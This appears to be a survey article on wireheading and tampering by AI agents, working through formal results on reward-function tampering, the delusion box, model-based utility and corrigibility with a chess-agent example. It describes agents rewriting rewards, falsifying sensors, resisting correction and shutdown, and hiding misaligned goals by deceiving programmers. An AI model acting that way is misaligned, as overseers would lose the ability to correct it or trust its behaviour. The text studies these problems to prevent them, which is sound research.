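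They offer this as an argument rather than a rigorous theorem, and suggest that real reward-seeking agents would behave similarly under reasonable circumstances. The result depends on the Simpleton's reward being 0. If the Simpleton also received 1 on every step, the agent would have no reason to protect its code.

Wanting a high score doesn't guarantee self-preservation in animals either. Yampolskiy traces the word "wireheading" to experiments in the 1950s by James Olds and Peter Milner, who let rats press a lever to stimulate the reward areas of their own brains. The rats would cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, but they lost interest in food and water and died early. A rat presumably doesn't foresee that dying will end the stimulation. An agent that plans ahead could foresee this and might keep itself alive to prevent it.

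How dangerous a survival agent would be depends on what threatens it and what it can do. In one scenario Yampolskiy collects, a machine subdues or kills people because they might interfere with its reward. He also reports the view that machines able to reward themselves would do nothing useful, so no one would have a reason to pay for building them. Ring and Orseau expect a survival agent to explore its surroundings, since understanding them helps it avoid danger, but only as far as it can do so safely. In one of their examples, the environment deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, and then restores it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never takes that action again, so it doesn't find out if the danger later disappears.

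## Judging by the present utility function: who tampers and who does not

Under before-action evaluation, the chess agent uses its original function to score the plan to install "return 1". The plan should get a low score because it leads to bad chess, but this protects against tampering only if the agent predicts the bad chess.

### Schmidhuber, Omohundro and Hibbard

Everitt and Hutter think that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter reward-function tampering, because he was designing a program that could rewrite all of its own code. The program in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the environment, and a proof searcher, which goes through possible rewrites looking for a proof that one of them is useful. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code,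 the environment and the utility function.

A Gödel machine rewrites its code only after proving that rewriting now has higher utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. It evaluates both options with its current utility function, so it can replace that function only if the replacement is provably better according to the current one. If the chess agent were a Gödel machine, it would have to prove that installing "return 1" brings in more reward from the chess program than continuing to play. No such proof exists if its axioms describe the game correctly.

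A first rewrite might replace the proof searcher itself, and later rewrites could then do damage. Schmidhuber's answer is that the machine must prove the first rewrite useful, taking into account all the later rewrites it leads to. The proof compares making the rewrite now with continuing to search, which includes every better rewrite the machine might find later. A rewrite that passes the test is therefore also better than waiting for another.

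This guarantee requires consistent axioms, a utility function that the designer can write down formally, and a machine that ignores any improvement it can't prove. The guarantee protects the machine's goal but not its intelligence. Schmidhuber notes that if a task rewards repeating one simple action forever, as quickly as possible, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. The result resembles a Simpleton, but here the change is an improvement according to the old utility function.

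In *The basic AI drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) argued informally for a much broader claim, that almost all advanced systems will come to protect their utility functions from modification, though he allowed for some exceptions. He calls this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. Everitt and colleagues restate his reasoning as follows: an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if its future versions pursue the same goal. This assumes that the agent can foresee what its future versions will do and that it judges the result by its present goal. The after-action chess agent may foresee everything correctly, but it judges the result by the new function, so it has no such drive.

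Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of the claim. At each step, his agent chooses an action together with the policy it will use next, and a single utility function scores the whole future. Let π* be the policy that always chooses the pair with the highest value. According to Hibbard's Proposition 4, π* always chooses to keep itself, given three assumptions:

- The discount factor is constant, so the agent's ranking of two distant plans doesn't change as they get closer.
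- The environment can neither read nor write the agent's program.
- The agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history, the agent would do strictly better by switching to another policy, π′. Then π′ is worth more than π* after some observation. Both policies share the same history up to that point, so it adds the same score to each, and the difference can only come from what they choose next. But π* by definition chooses the pair with the highest value, so π′ can't choose a better one.

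Hibbard's agent can still learn. It improves its predictions by looking back over its record of actions and observations, and the proposition doesn't rule this out. But the agent won't change its utility function or its discount factor.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption about strict improvement, under which the agent leaves things as they are whenever there is a tie. Hibbard thought this reasonable, since an agent has no reason to make the effort to change itself for no gain. But an agent with a bad forecast may see a tie where there is really a large loss.

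### Two forecasts of the same rewrite

Everitt and colleagues separate the good forecast from the bad one by defining two kinds of before-action agent. Let t be the step at which the agent is choosing, and k any step it imagines from then on. In simplified notation:

ignorant value of aₖ = expected value of [uₜ(hₖ) + γ × (value of continuing from hₖ under the present policy)]

realistic value of aₖ = expected value of [uₜ(hₖ) + γ × (value of continuing from hₖ under the policy that aₖ installs)]

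Both equations use the present utility function, uₜ, throughout, and they differ only in which policy makes the later choices. The ignorant agent assumes its present policy will keep choosing, whatever it installs, while the realistic agent expects the newly installed policy to choose. If the action installs a utility function instead of a policy, the realistic agent expects its later self to choose whatever is best by that new function.

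For the chess agent, honest play scores 0.6 per step and totals 6 with a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent installs "return 1", it scores 0.6 on that step and 0.1 on every later step by the original function, so the true total is:

0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5

The realistic agent values rewriting at 1.5 and not rewriting at 6, so it refuses to rewrite. The ignorant agent expects to go on playing honest chess after the rewrite, so it values rewriting at 0.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 6, the same as not rewriting.

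| Agent | Value of honest play | Value of installing "return 1" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic (after-action) | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant (before-action) | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic (before-action) | 6 | 1.5 | Refuses |

The realistic agent has no reason to rewrite later, either. One honest turn followed by a rewrite is worth 0.6 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.95. The total gets closer to 6, the value of never rewriting, the longer the agent waits, but it never reaches 6, so the best plan is never to rewrite.

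### Theorem 15: the ignorant agent is indifferent

The tie at 6 follows from Theorem 15 of Everitt and colleagues. According to the theorem, the ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in the self-modification they make after one particular history.

The proof compares the two policies from the step where they differ. Both make the same move in the world at that step. The agent's beliefs and utility function don't depend on the record of modifications, so it expects the same percepts with the same probabilities and gives the step the same score. For all later steps, the ignorant agent assumes that the policy it started with is still in control. The theorem considers only policies that don't depend on past modifications, so the two policies keep making the same moves, and every later step gets the same score too.

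An ignorant agent therefore has no incentive either to install "return 1" or to avoid installing it. If it broke the tie by tossing a coin on every turn, its chance of getting through ten turns without rewriting would be about one in a thousand. Everitt and colleagues list self-damage as the main risk for this kind of agent. For example, it might wreck its own circuitry without expecting to behave any differently afterwards.

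The model assumes that a modification has no side effects. If it had any, the ignorant agent's choice would depend on them. Suppose typing the command uses up the turn, which then scores 0. The agent values rewriting at 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 and refuses, but only because it would lose that turn's score. If the command instead raised the turn's score from 0.6 to 0.61, the agent would type it and lose about 4.5 in total for a gain of 0.01.

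Under Hibbard's rule, an agent modifies itself only if it expects a strict improvement. An ignorant agent following this rule would leave its utility function alone, since it sees no gain in rewriting it. This would hide the problem, because the agent's forecast would still be wrong, and any small advantage in rewriting could lead it to do so.

An agent can be ignorant because of how it models the world. Designers often treat an agent as separate from its environment, so that its actions can't affect the agent itself, and Everitt and colleagues say that agents built this way are typically ignorant. But an agent could also model its own changes accurately and still use the ignorant formula to choose, so a better model helps only if the formula uses it.

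### Theorem 16: the realistic agent makes only harmless changes

The realistic agent's initial policy chooses only its first action. That action also selects the policy for the second step, which selects the policy for the third, and so on. After many steps, the agent may be following a policy the designer has never seen. Theorem 16 concerns how well these later policies serve the initial utility function, u₁.

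Suppose the initial policy is optimal under the realistic value function, and neither the agent's beliefs nor u₁ depends on the record of modifications. Then, at every step the agent reaches, the action the current policy chooses has the same value under u₁ as the action the initial policy would have chosen.

The proof is by induction, which means showing that the first step is optimal and that each optimal step leads to another:

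1. The first action is optimal because the initial policy is.
2. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally up to and including step t. Its action at step t includes the choice of a policy for step t + 1.
3. Suppose that policy would choose badly after some percept. Keeping the initial policy would have been strictly better after that percept and no worse after any other.
4. The agent's beliefs give every percept some probability, so keeping the initial policy would also have had a strictly higher expected value. The choice at step t was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

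The theorem doesn't rule out all self-modification. The chess agent could install a function that returns half the original reward. This function ranks every course of events the same way as the original, so the agent would play just as well and have no reason to object. Everitt and colleagues call such changes essentially harmless.

Before-action evaluation also doesn't stop an imperfect agent from improving itself. Suppose an upgrade to the chess agent's policy would raise its average score to 0.7 per step if it works and lower it to 0.1 if it fails. If the agent can't undo the change and gives it a probability p of working, its expected total score with the upgrade is 0.6 + 9 × (0.7p + 0.1(1 − p)) = 1.5 + 5.4p. This exceeds the 6 it expects without the upgrade if p is above about 83%. An agent that judges by its present function would then install the upgrade, because it expects to play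 better chess as measured by that function.

### What Theorem 16 adds to Hibbard's result

Hibbard's proposition establishes that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but an agent might follow another optimal policy that does. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, so the agent will make only harmless changes however it breaks ties between them. Everitt and colleagues consider this result more relevant to safety, because a designer wants to know that things can't go wrong.

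They also point out that Hibbard's statement holds for ignorant agents. The ignorant chess agent has an optimal policy that never installs "return 1", but it has another, also worth 6, that installs it immediately. For the realistic agent, installing "return 1" is worth only 1.5, so no optimal policy includes it.

Theorem 16 holds only for histories that the agent reaches. Suppose the chess agent always opens with a knight move because that is its best opening. It could install a policy that plays perfectly after the knight move but loses every game that begins with a pawn move. Since the agent never opens with a pawn, it calculates no loss from this flaw and rates the policy as highly as a flawless one.

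Within the model, the flaw never affects what the agent does, but on a real machine it could, for instance if an operator made the first move by hand. The flaw does not extend to the opponent's replies, because the agent considers every reply possible. A policy that played badly after even a very unlikely reply would have a slightly lower expected value, so a realistic agent would not install it.

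### How much the definitions already contain

One might object that these theorems only restate their definitions, and Everitt and colleagues partly agree. They call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, because the realistic agent maximises exactly what they use to measure performance, the total utility as judged by u₁.

Theorem 16 goes a little further than this because it also covers the choices made by policies that the agent installs later. But it relies on the familiar fact that each part of an optimal plan that the agent might have to carry out is also optimal. Theorem 15 also follows almost directly from its definition, because an agent that ignores the effects of a modification will not count them for or against it.

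If an agent can't modify itself, the hedonistic, ignorant and realistic formulas all give the same values, so a designer who hadn't considered self-modification could use any of them without noticing a difference. Once the agent can modify itself, the hedonistic formula gives it a reason to tamper, the ignorant formula makes it indifferent, and the realistic formula gives it a reason not to. Everitt and colleagues also point out that Omohundro's argument that agents will try to preserve their goals applies only to an agent that anticipates the consequences of self-modification and judges them by its current utility function.

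The objection is stronger against using Theorem 16 to argue that real machines will protect their goals. The theorem assumes that the initial policy is exactly optimal and that the agent knows what each modification does. If a before-action agent mistakenly believed that installing "return 1" would improve its chess, it would install it. The theorem's guarantee also covers only the utility function, so the agent might still reprogram the chess interface to report wins that never happened.

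### When a change is coming anyway

In the two-step game from the comments on Heinisch's post, an outside program changes the payoffs after the agent's first choice and before its second. An ignorant agent plays like Heinisch's Agent 1 and gets −1 under the original payoffs, while a realistic agent plays like the fourth agent and gets 1.

The realistic agent gets 1, well short of the 10 it could have had if its payoffs had stayed the same. If it could block the program before making its first choice, it could send A twice and get 10, so it would give up as many as 9 points to block it.

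The ignorant agent would give up nothing to interfere, because it already expects to get 10. An agent that judged by the final payoffs would also give up nothing, because it can get a result it counts as 10 whether or not the program runs. So of these agents, only the one that judges by its present payoffs and forecasts correctly has a reason to interfere.

This is a small-scale case of Omohundro's goal preservation. The realistic agent's foresight keeps it from damaging its own utility function, but also gives it a reason to stop anyone else from changing that function. Whether this resistance is acceptable depends on whether the change would have been an improvement.

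### Current-reward-function optimisation

Everitt and Hutter study the same two forecasts in reinforcement learning, where a user may also update the agent's reward function. They call the reinforcement-learning form of before-action evaluation current-RF optimisation, with RF short for reward function. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at step t, and Θₜ the settings that define the reward function in place at that step. At step k, the two kinds of agent try to maximise different sums:

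standard agent: the sum over later steps t of the reward for Sₜ under Θₜ

current-RF agent: the sum over later steps t of the reward for Sₜ under Θₖ

The standard agent gets each reward from whichever reward function is in place when the reward arrives, so it can gain by changing the function. The current-RF agent simulates possible futures and scores them all with the function in place now, which requires applying that function to imagined states. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent receives only a number for each state it visits, so *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* (Everitt, Kumar and Hutter) proposes giving the agent access to the function itself.

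Everitt and Hutter analyse the incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Most arrows run from a cause to its effect, but an arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of its rewards, and even then the incentive may not exist.

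For the standard agent, the diagram contains two kinds of path from the first action, A₁, to the next reward, R₂:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The agent can earn reward by changing the world, as its designer wants (the upper path), or by changing the reward function (the lower path). Current-RF optimisation removes the lower path, because Θ₁ determines all the rewards that matter to A₁. A different Θ₁ might give the agent more reward, but Θ₁ is already fixed when the agent acts. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) presents this simple form of the idea as an elegant solution.

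If the reward function changes, the agent's first action serves Θ₁ and its second serves Θ₂, so the two may work against each other. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that spends several steps pushing rocks into a goal area and then, after its reward function changes, pushes them out again to make room for diamonds. They call this time-inconsistency and distinguish agents that consider it from agents that ignore it.

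### Considering or ignoring time-inconsistency

An agent that considers time-inconsistency predicts that its later actions will serve whatever reward function is then in place. It is the counterpart of the realistic agent, and Everitt and Hutter note that they previously used that name for it. Its diagram contains a longer path:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

Here Θ₁ still determines the reward R₃, but the agent can influence its second action, A₂, through the reward function it will have then. The best way to make A₂ serve Θ₁ is to keep the reward function unchanged, so this agent may have a reason to preserve it.

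An agent that ignores time-inconsistency makes its plans as if it will choose all its later actions using its current reward function. This assumption is false, because the agent will choose each later action using whatever reward function is in place by then. But in its plan, Θ₂ has no effect on A₂, so the longer path disappears, and with it any reason to influence Θ₂. This agent plans much as the ignorant agent does, except that the designer has chosen its false assumption on purpose.

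These conclusions depend on up to three assumptions:

- The reward function is private, meaning that it can't affect the world except through the agent's actions. If others could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. Hibbard made a similar assumption when he barred the environment from reading the agent's program.
- The reward function is uninformative, meaning that it carries no information about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might modify it because the user's reaction could reveal something useful.
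- The reward function is state-based, meaning that the reward for each step depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in place at the time. A function that gave points for remaining unchanged would break this assumption.

The agent that ignores time-inconsistency doesn't need the reward function to be uninformative. It plans as if its later selves will never look at their reward functions, so it sees no way to learn from those functions.

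Everitt and Hutter illustrate the difference with a small grid world in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The intended task is to gather diamonds. One setting determines the reward for each diamond in the goal area and another the reward for each rock, and both can be either +1 or −1. Each setting has its own square, and the agent flips the setting by stepping on that square. The user occupies another square and, when the agent steps on it, corrects the reward function to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start, the reward function rewards rocks instead of diamonds.

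| Agent | Assumptions needed | Possible reason to influence the reward function | Best behaviour in the grid world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | To get more reward | Sets both rewards to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Current-RF, considers time-inconsistency | Private, uninformative, state-based | Only to preserve it | Avoids the user and the setting squares, and gathers rocks |
| Current-RF, ignores time-inconsistency | Private, state-based | None | Neither avoids the user nor changes the settings itself, and gathers diamonds after the correction |

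Neither of the current-RF agents tries to get a higher score by changing its reward function. But the agent with the accurate forecast gathers rocks, because its initial reward function was wrong and it avoids the user who would have corrected it. The agent with the false forecast also sets out to gather rocks, but it has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction and then gathers diamonds.

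Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's post describes an earlier version of this world, in which the initial reward function was correct. Words on a grid spell out the reward rule, and the agent can change the rule by pushing the words around. The rule initially rewards diamonds, but there are more rocks than diamonds, so an agent can earn more by pushing the reward word first and then collecting rocks. In their experiment, a standard agent quickly learned to do this, while an agent trained with a learning version of current-RF optimisation did not tamper. The standard agent collected more reward, but the current-RF agent collected many more diamonds, which was what the user wanted.

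Preserving the reward function would have helped the user in the earlier world, but in the later one it works against the user. Everitt and Hutter conclude that the choice between the two designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

The accidents are a real drawback of ignoring time-inconsistency. If one of the setting squares lay on the shortest route to the rocks, such an agent would walk over it, because it expects to keep gathering rocks whatever the setting is. The chess agent has the same weakness if it ignores the effects of self-modification. It would let a programmer correct its utility function, but it would also value "return 1" at 6, the same as honest play.

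## Tampering with what the utility function reads

The realistic chess agent refuses to install "return 1", but its original utility function returns whatever reward the chess program sends. Suppose the agent can also reprogram the chess program to send a reward of 1 on every turn, whatever happens on the board. Reprogramming takes one turn, which scores 0, and every later turn scores 1 by the original function. The plan totals 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, against 6 for honest play, so the agent reprograms the chess program.

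An agent tampers with its input when it falsifies the percepts that its utility function scores. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their chess example that Theorem 16 doesn't rule this out. Evaluating actions beforehand gives the agent no reason to avoid it, because the agent has forecast the future correctly and judged it by its current utility function. Everitt and Hutter give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

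### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau model input tampering with a "delusion box", a mechanism between the environment and the agent. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action that goes to the environment and a small program that goes to the box. The environment sends back an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At the start, the program passes every observation through unchanged.

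A reward-seeking agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 on every step. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r̄ its average reward without the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that honest behaviour would earn the maximum if there were no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, once

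P > 1/(2 − r̄)

For the chess agent, with an average of 0.6, the threshold is about 71%. Exploration can make the agent more confident than that.

A goal-seeking agent can have the box produce the shortest series of observations that counts as reaching its goal. In Ring and Orseau's set-up, each step of delay halves the value of the goal. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and faking the observations takes three, the box is worth trying when its chance of working is above 1/2⁷ (about 0.8%).

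A prediction-seeking agent, which scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, programs the box to output something predictable. The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception, because it learns nothing about the world behind the box from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that an ideal knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the box. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box's programs can't generate all observations at random with equal probability, since such a box would supply endless surprises. The book also points out that knowledge-seeking agents have very specialised utility functions, so they offer little help to a designer who wants an agent to do something else.

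Using the box impairs some agents more than others. The reward-seeking agent can falsify the reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents generally have to overwrite what they see, so they can no longer detect threats. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might first find a safe state, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, before using the box. Everitt and Hutter note that an agent has less reason to tamper when it needs the same observations that its reward function uses. This deterrent is absent if the agent and its reward function have separate sensors.

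Ring and Orseau remark that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would not avoid the delusion box either, since its safeguard applies only to rewrites of its own code.

### Hibbard's remedy: score the model, not the observations

Hibbard proposed that an agent compute its utility in two steps, first inferring a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then scoring the state of the world according to that model. He compares this with caring about his dogs. He can't see them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he bases his evaluation on that belief. A film can change what he sees and hears without changing how he thinks the dogs are doing.

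His main example has three hidden variables, s, r and v, each either true or false. They change at every step according to three rules:

- s becomes true if exactly one of r and v was true on the previous step, and false otherwise. With probability 0.01, it takes the opposite value instead.
- r takes the previous value of s.
- v takes the previous value of r.

The agent has two sensor readings, o and p, which normally show s and v. It never sees r. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a typical run looks like this:

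| Step | s (shown by o) | r (hidden) | v (shown by p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unless one of the random reversals intervenes, the sequence then starts again.

The agent's action also consists of true-or-false settings: a, b, c and d. Setting b to true switches on the delusion box, which makes o and p show the values the agent has chosen for c and d. The agent uses a to guess the value of the environment variable that the sensors don't show. The utility function returns 1 if the guess is correct and 0 otherwise.

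The agent spends a training period learning the rules before it starts using this utility function. The readings repeat every seven steps, but two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, so there must be at least one more variable. If the agent overwrites its readings for a few steps and then stops, the sequence usually resumes where it would have been without the overwriting. The position in the sequence must therefore be stored outside the readings, and the agent's model comes to separate the sensor reading o from the variable s. Hibbard argues, but does not prove, that the agent is very likely to learn the correct rules.

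Hibbard's Proposition 3 is that an agent that has learned this model will not set b to true. Its expected score on any step is the probability that its guess matches r. If it knows nothing about r, its expected score is 0.5 whichever way it guesses. To do better, it has to know more about r, and it learns about r from the readings the delusion box would overwrite.

The rules make it possible to calculate the cost. Since r takes the previous value of s, an agent that keeps watching can copy its last reading of o into a, and it scores 1 every time. Once it misses a reading, it has to predict s from the rules, and any random reversal it didn't see can throw it off. Hibbard doesn't give these figures, but they follow from his rules:

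| Consecutive readings missed | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | about 0.94 |
| 100 | about 0.66 |

The score approaches 0.5 as the blindness continues. The agent gains nothing by overwriting the readings, because this has no effect on r. An agent that instead scored 1 whenever o was true would switch on the box at once and set o to true forever.

In a second example, the utility function concerns a variable that the agent does observe, and the agent has to predict its next value. The value can change only on every fourth step, when it is random. An agent that watches the variable is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, for an average of (3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. A blind agent averages 0.5.

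Both examples depend on randomness. If the rule for s never failed, an agent that had learned the rules and the current state could stop observing and still match r every time. Hibbard notes that an agent in a deterministic world that it has fully learned places no extra value on continued observation, so it would have no reason either to use the delusion box or to avoid it. He also acknowledges that two examples are not a proof for a broad class of agents.

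### Histories, beliefs and what a designer has to know

Everitt and Hutter give a more general account, in which an agent tampers with its input when it changes how its observations relate to the features of the world that matter to the task, beyond the range the designer intended. A robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows but stays within that range, while one that tapes a picture of a diamond to the lens goes outside it, even though the camera still accurately records whatever is in front of it.

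In a grid world for this problem, the agent sees only four squares at a time and earns reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add a fake diamond to its view by stepping on a special square, and the fake stays in view as it moves. The agent earns the most reward by filling all four squares with fakes and then going to look at the goal area.

One remedy is to let the reward function use the whole history of actions and observations. In the grid world, such a function could give reward only if the agent steps up, steps right and then stops, which is an efficient way to push the real diamond into place. Everitt and Hutter show that a suitable function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. But a designer who knew that policy could program it directly. A more useful function would reward success however the agent achieved it, but such a function is difficult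 to design when the agent can influence the evidence.

The other remedy is Hibbard's, which they restate as a reward function that takes the agent's beliefs as its input. It has two requirements:

- The reward function must interpret the beliefs correctly. Otherwise the agent may be able to score highly by entering a belief state that the function misreads.
- The observations must sometimes reveal progress on the task. An agent that learns by predicting its observations has no reason to keep track of diamonds that will never affect what it sees. The grid world meets this requirement because the agent can clear the fakes from its view.

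Further learning can also make the reward function encourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose the agent's model represents 90% confidence in one state and 10% in another as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model lists the two states in the opposite order. The same reward function would now encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this may try to protect its present model from retraining. Everitt and Hutter can remove that incentive by having the agent plan as if its model will stay the same, just as it can ignore future changes to its reward function.

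A history-based or belief-based function can't prevent its own replacement, because it can't penalise anything once another function is in its place. Before-action evaluation deals with replacement but leaves the inputs exposed. The chess agent needs both protections, as its best plan in each case shows:

| | Function scores the reward received | Function scores the board in the agent's model |
|---|---|---|
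| After-action evaluation | Installs "return 1" | Installs "return 1" |
| Before-action evaluation, with a realistic forecast | Reprograms the chess program | Plays chess |

The bottom-right result assumes that the model is accurate and that the function has found the board in it.

### Finding the valued thing in the model

That last assumption is the main weakness of Hibbard's remedy. An agent in the wider world has to learn its model, so the designer must describe the valued thing before knowing how the agent will represent it. The designer of a chess program avoids this problem by knowing the rules in advance and building in the model of the board. In Hibbard's example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", and it works because the learned model contains exactly one such variable. His more realistic example is a function that returns 1 when John Smith is healthy,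 which requires the agent to locate both John Smith and his health in its model. If nothing fits the description, the agent fails or must keep learning until something does.

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair answer to the worry about inaccurate models, but a utility function can also be tied to the wrong part of an accurate model. An agent could predict exactly what the pistol will do and still equate "John Smith's health" with the readings on a hospital monitor.

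A good match can also be lost when the agent improves its model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms, and the goal no longer has a clear meaning. A goal defined on percepts would survive, since the agent's inputs stay the same, but de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it.

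He proposes translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, then applying the old utility function. A computer searches for the translation that best lets each model reproduce the other's predictions. In his test, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four cells, then finds that it has five. The best translation from ten runs gives the new right-hand end a utility of 1 and every other cell 0, as one would hope.

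The test is easy because the agent can see when it is at the end. If the goal were instead to stand in the third of the four cells, the same translation would give the third of the five cells a utility of about 0.5 and the fourth a utility of 1, and it is much less obvious that the designer would want this. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models.

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study translation between two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. They give conditions under which one agent's variables are guaranteed to be a function of the other's, and the guarantee allows for small errors in meeting those conditions. This would help Hibbard's remedy most if the things people value meet the conditions, which the theorems alone can't establish.

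Another reply is to have the agent learn what to value. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* points out that a designer may be unable to write a utility function over the internal states of a neural network, and proposes that the agent infer the function from its rewards. A naive version of this fails because the agent takes any reward as evidence of the state's true value. It therefore treats a high reward from a rigged sensor as proof of success, and behaves exactly like an ordinary reward-seeker.

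Everitt and Hutter's solution in that paper is to allow an action only if, for any state, the reward the agent expects to receive matches the reward it thinks the true utility function would assign. This rule stops the chess agent from rigging its sensor, because it would then expect to receive 1 with near certainty, while it might think the position has only a 30% chance of being a win. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent evaluates actions by the resulting state of the world, using its current beliefs about the true function.

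The designer doesn't have to list the actions that count as cheating, or find where in the network the agent represents its sensors. But the agent's initial beliefs about the true utility function must agree with its reward predictions whenever its sensors are working properly, and the paper leaves open how to ensure this robustly. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

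Training an agent to report what it believes, so that a utility function can score the reports, may not avoid the matching problem. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) show why in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, developers train an AI to answer questions about the weather, using measurements of temperature, rain and wind but not of sunshine. Training could produce an agent that gives its honest best guess about the sunshine, or one that gives the answer the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' feedback is always correct during training, both agents do equally well.

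Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest agent. If a utility function relied on the other agent's reports, falsifying the sensors could raise the score again, because it would change what the developers would judge to be true. Such training could still sometimes produce an honest agent, and the proof doesn't cover methods that also examine how the agent works inside.

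## When the later standard may be the better one

An agent that judges actions before taking them protects its current utility function, even a bad one. That is a drawback if a designer wants to repair the function, if the agent is still learning what it should want, or if a person expects their values to improve.

### Repairing a faulty function

Suppose the chess agent's designer mistakenly gave it a function that rewards capturing pieces instead of winning, then notices and prepares to install a correct one. Carrying on unrepaired scores 0.6 per turn by the faulty function, or 6 in total with a discount factor of 0.9. After the repair the agent would play to win and capture fewer pieces, which might score 0.3 per turn by the faulty function. If the repair takes effect next turn, the total is 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.3. A realistic agent would give up as much as the difference, 2.7,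 to stop the designer. Theorem 16 doesn't help, because whether a change is harmless or harmful under it depends on the agent's initial function, which here is the faulty one.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, point out that the agent would resist correction even if it understood the mistake perfectly. An agent that maximises U may learn that its programmers meant it to maximise some other function, U*. It still rates a switch to U* poorly, because it uses U to rate the switch. It may also have reason to hide the difference by behaving as U* requires until it is powerful enough to avoid correction.

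Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. A corrigible agent also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it rewrites itself or builds new systems.

Even if a designer added a penalty for deception to U, the agent would gain if the programmers wrongly believed that U was what they wanted, so it would have a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to deceive anyone.

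### The shutdown button

To study this in a small model, Soares and colleagues use a button that tells the agent to shut down. The agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The programmers have a function for normal operation, U_N, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, which rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

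- shuts down if they press the button;
- has no reason to prevent them from pressing it;
- has no reason to press it itself, or to get them to press it;
- builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if those obey the button too;
- otherwise maximises U_N.

The obvious combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Whether this works depends on how many points the agent gets for shutting down. Suppose normal operation is worth 6 points and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will press the button. The agent can lower that chance to 10% by tricking them or raise it to 90% by provoking them, but either would reduce the value of normal operation to 5.5 points. These figures are invented, but the pattern follows two of the theorems in *Corrigibility*.

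| Points for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Trick them into not pressing | Provoke them into pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | **5.35** | 4.15 |
| 6 | **6** | 5.55 | 5.95 |
| 8 | 7 | 5.75 | **7.75** |

The agent will give up points to prevent shutdown if shutdown earns too few, and to cause it if shutdown earns too many. In the second case, an agent that can't reach the button might do something harmful so that the programmers will press it. In this example, any shutdown value between about 4.9 and 6.1 points removes both incentives, but the range narrows as manipulation takes fewer points. If manipulation takes almost none, shutdown has to be worth almost exactly 6.

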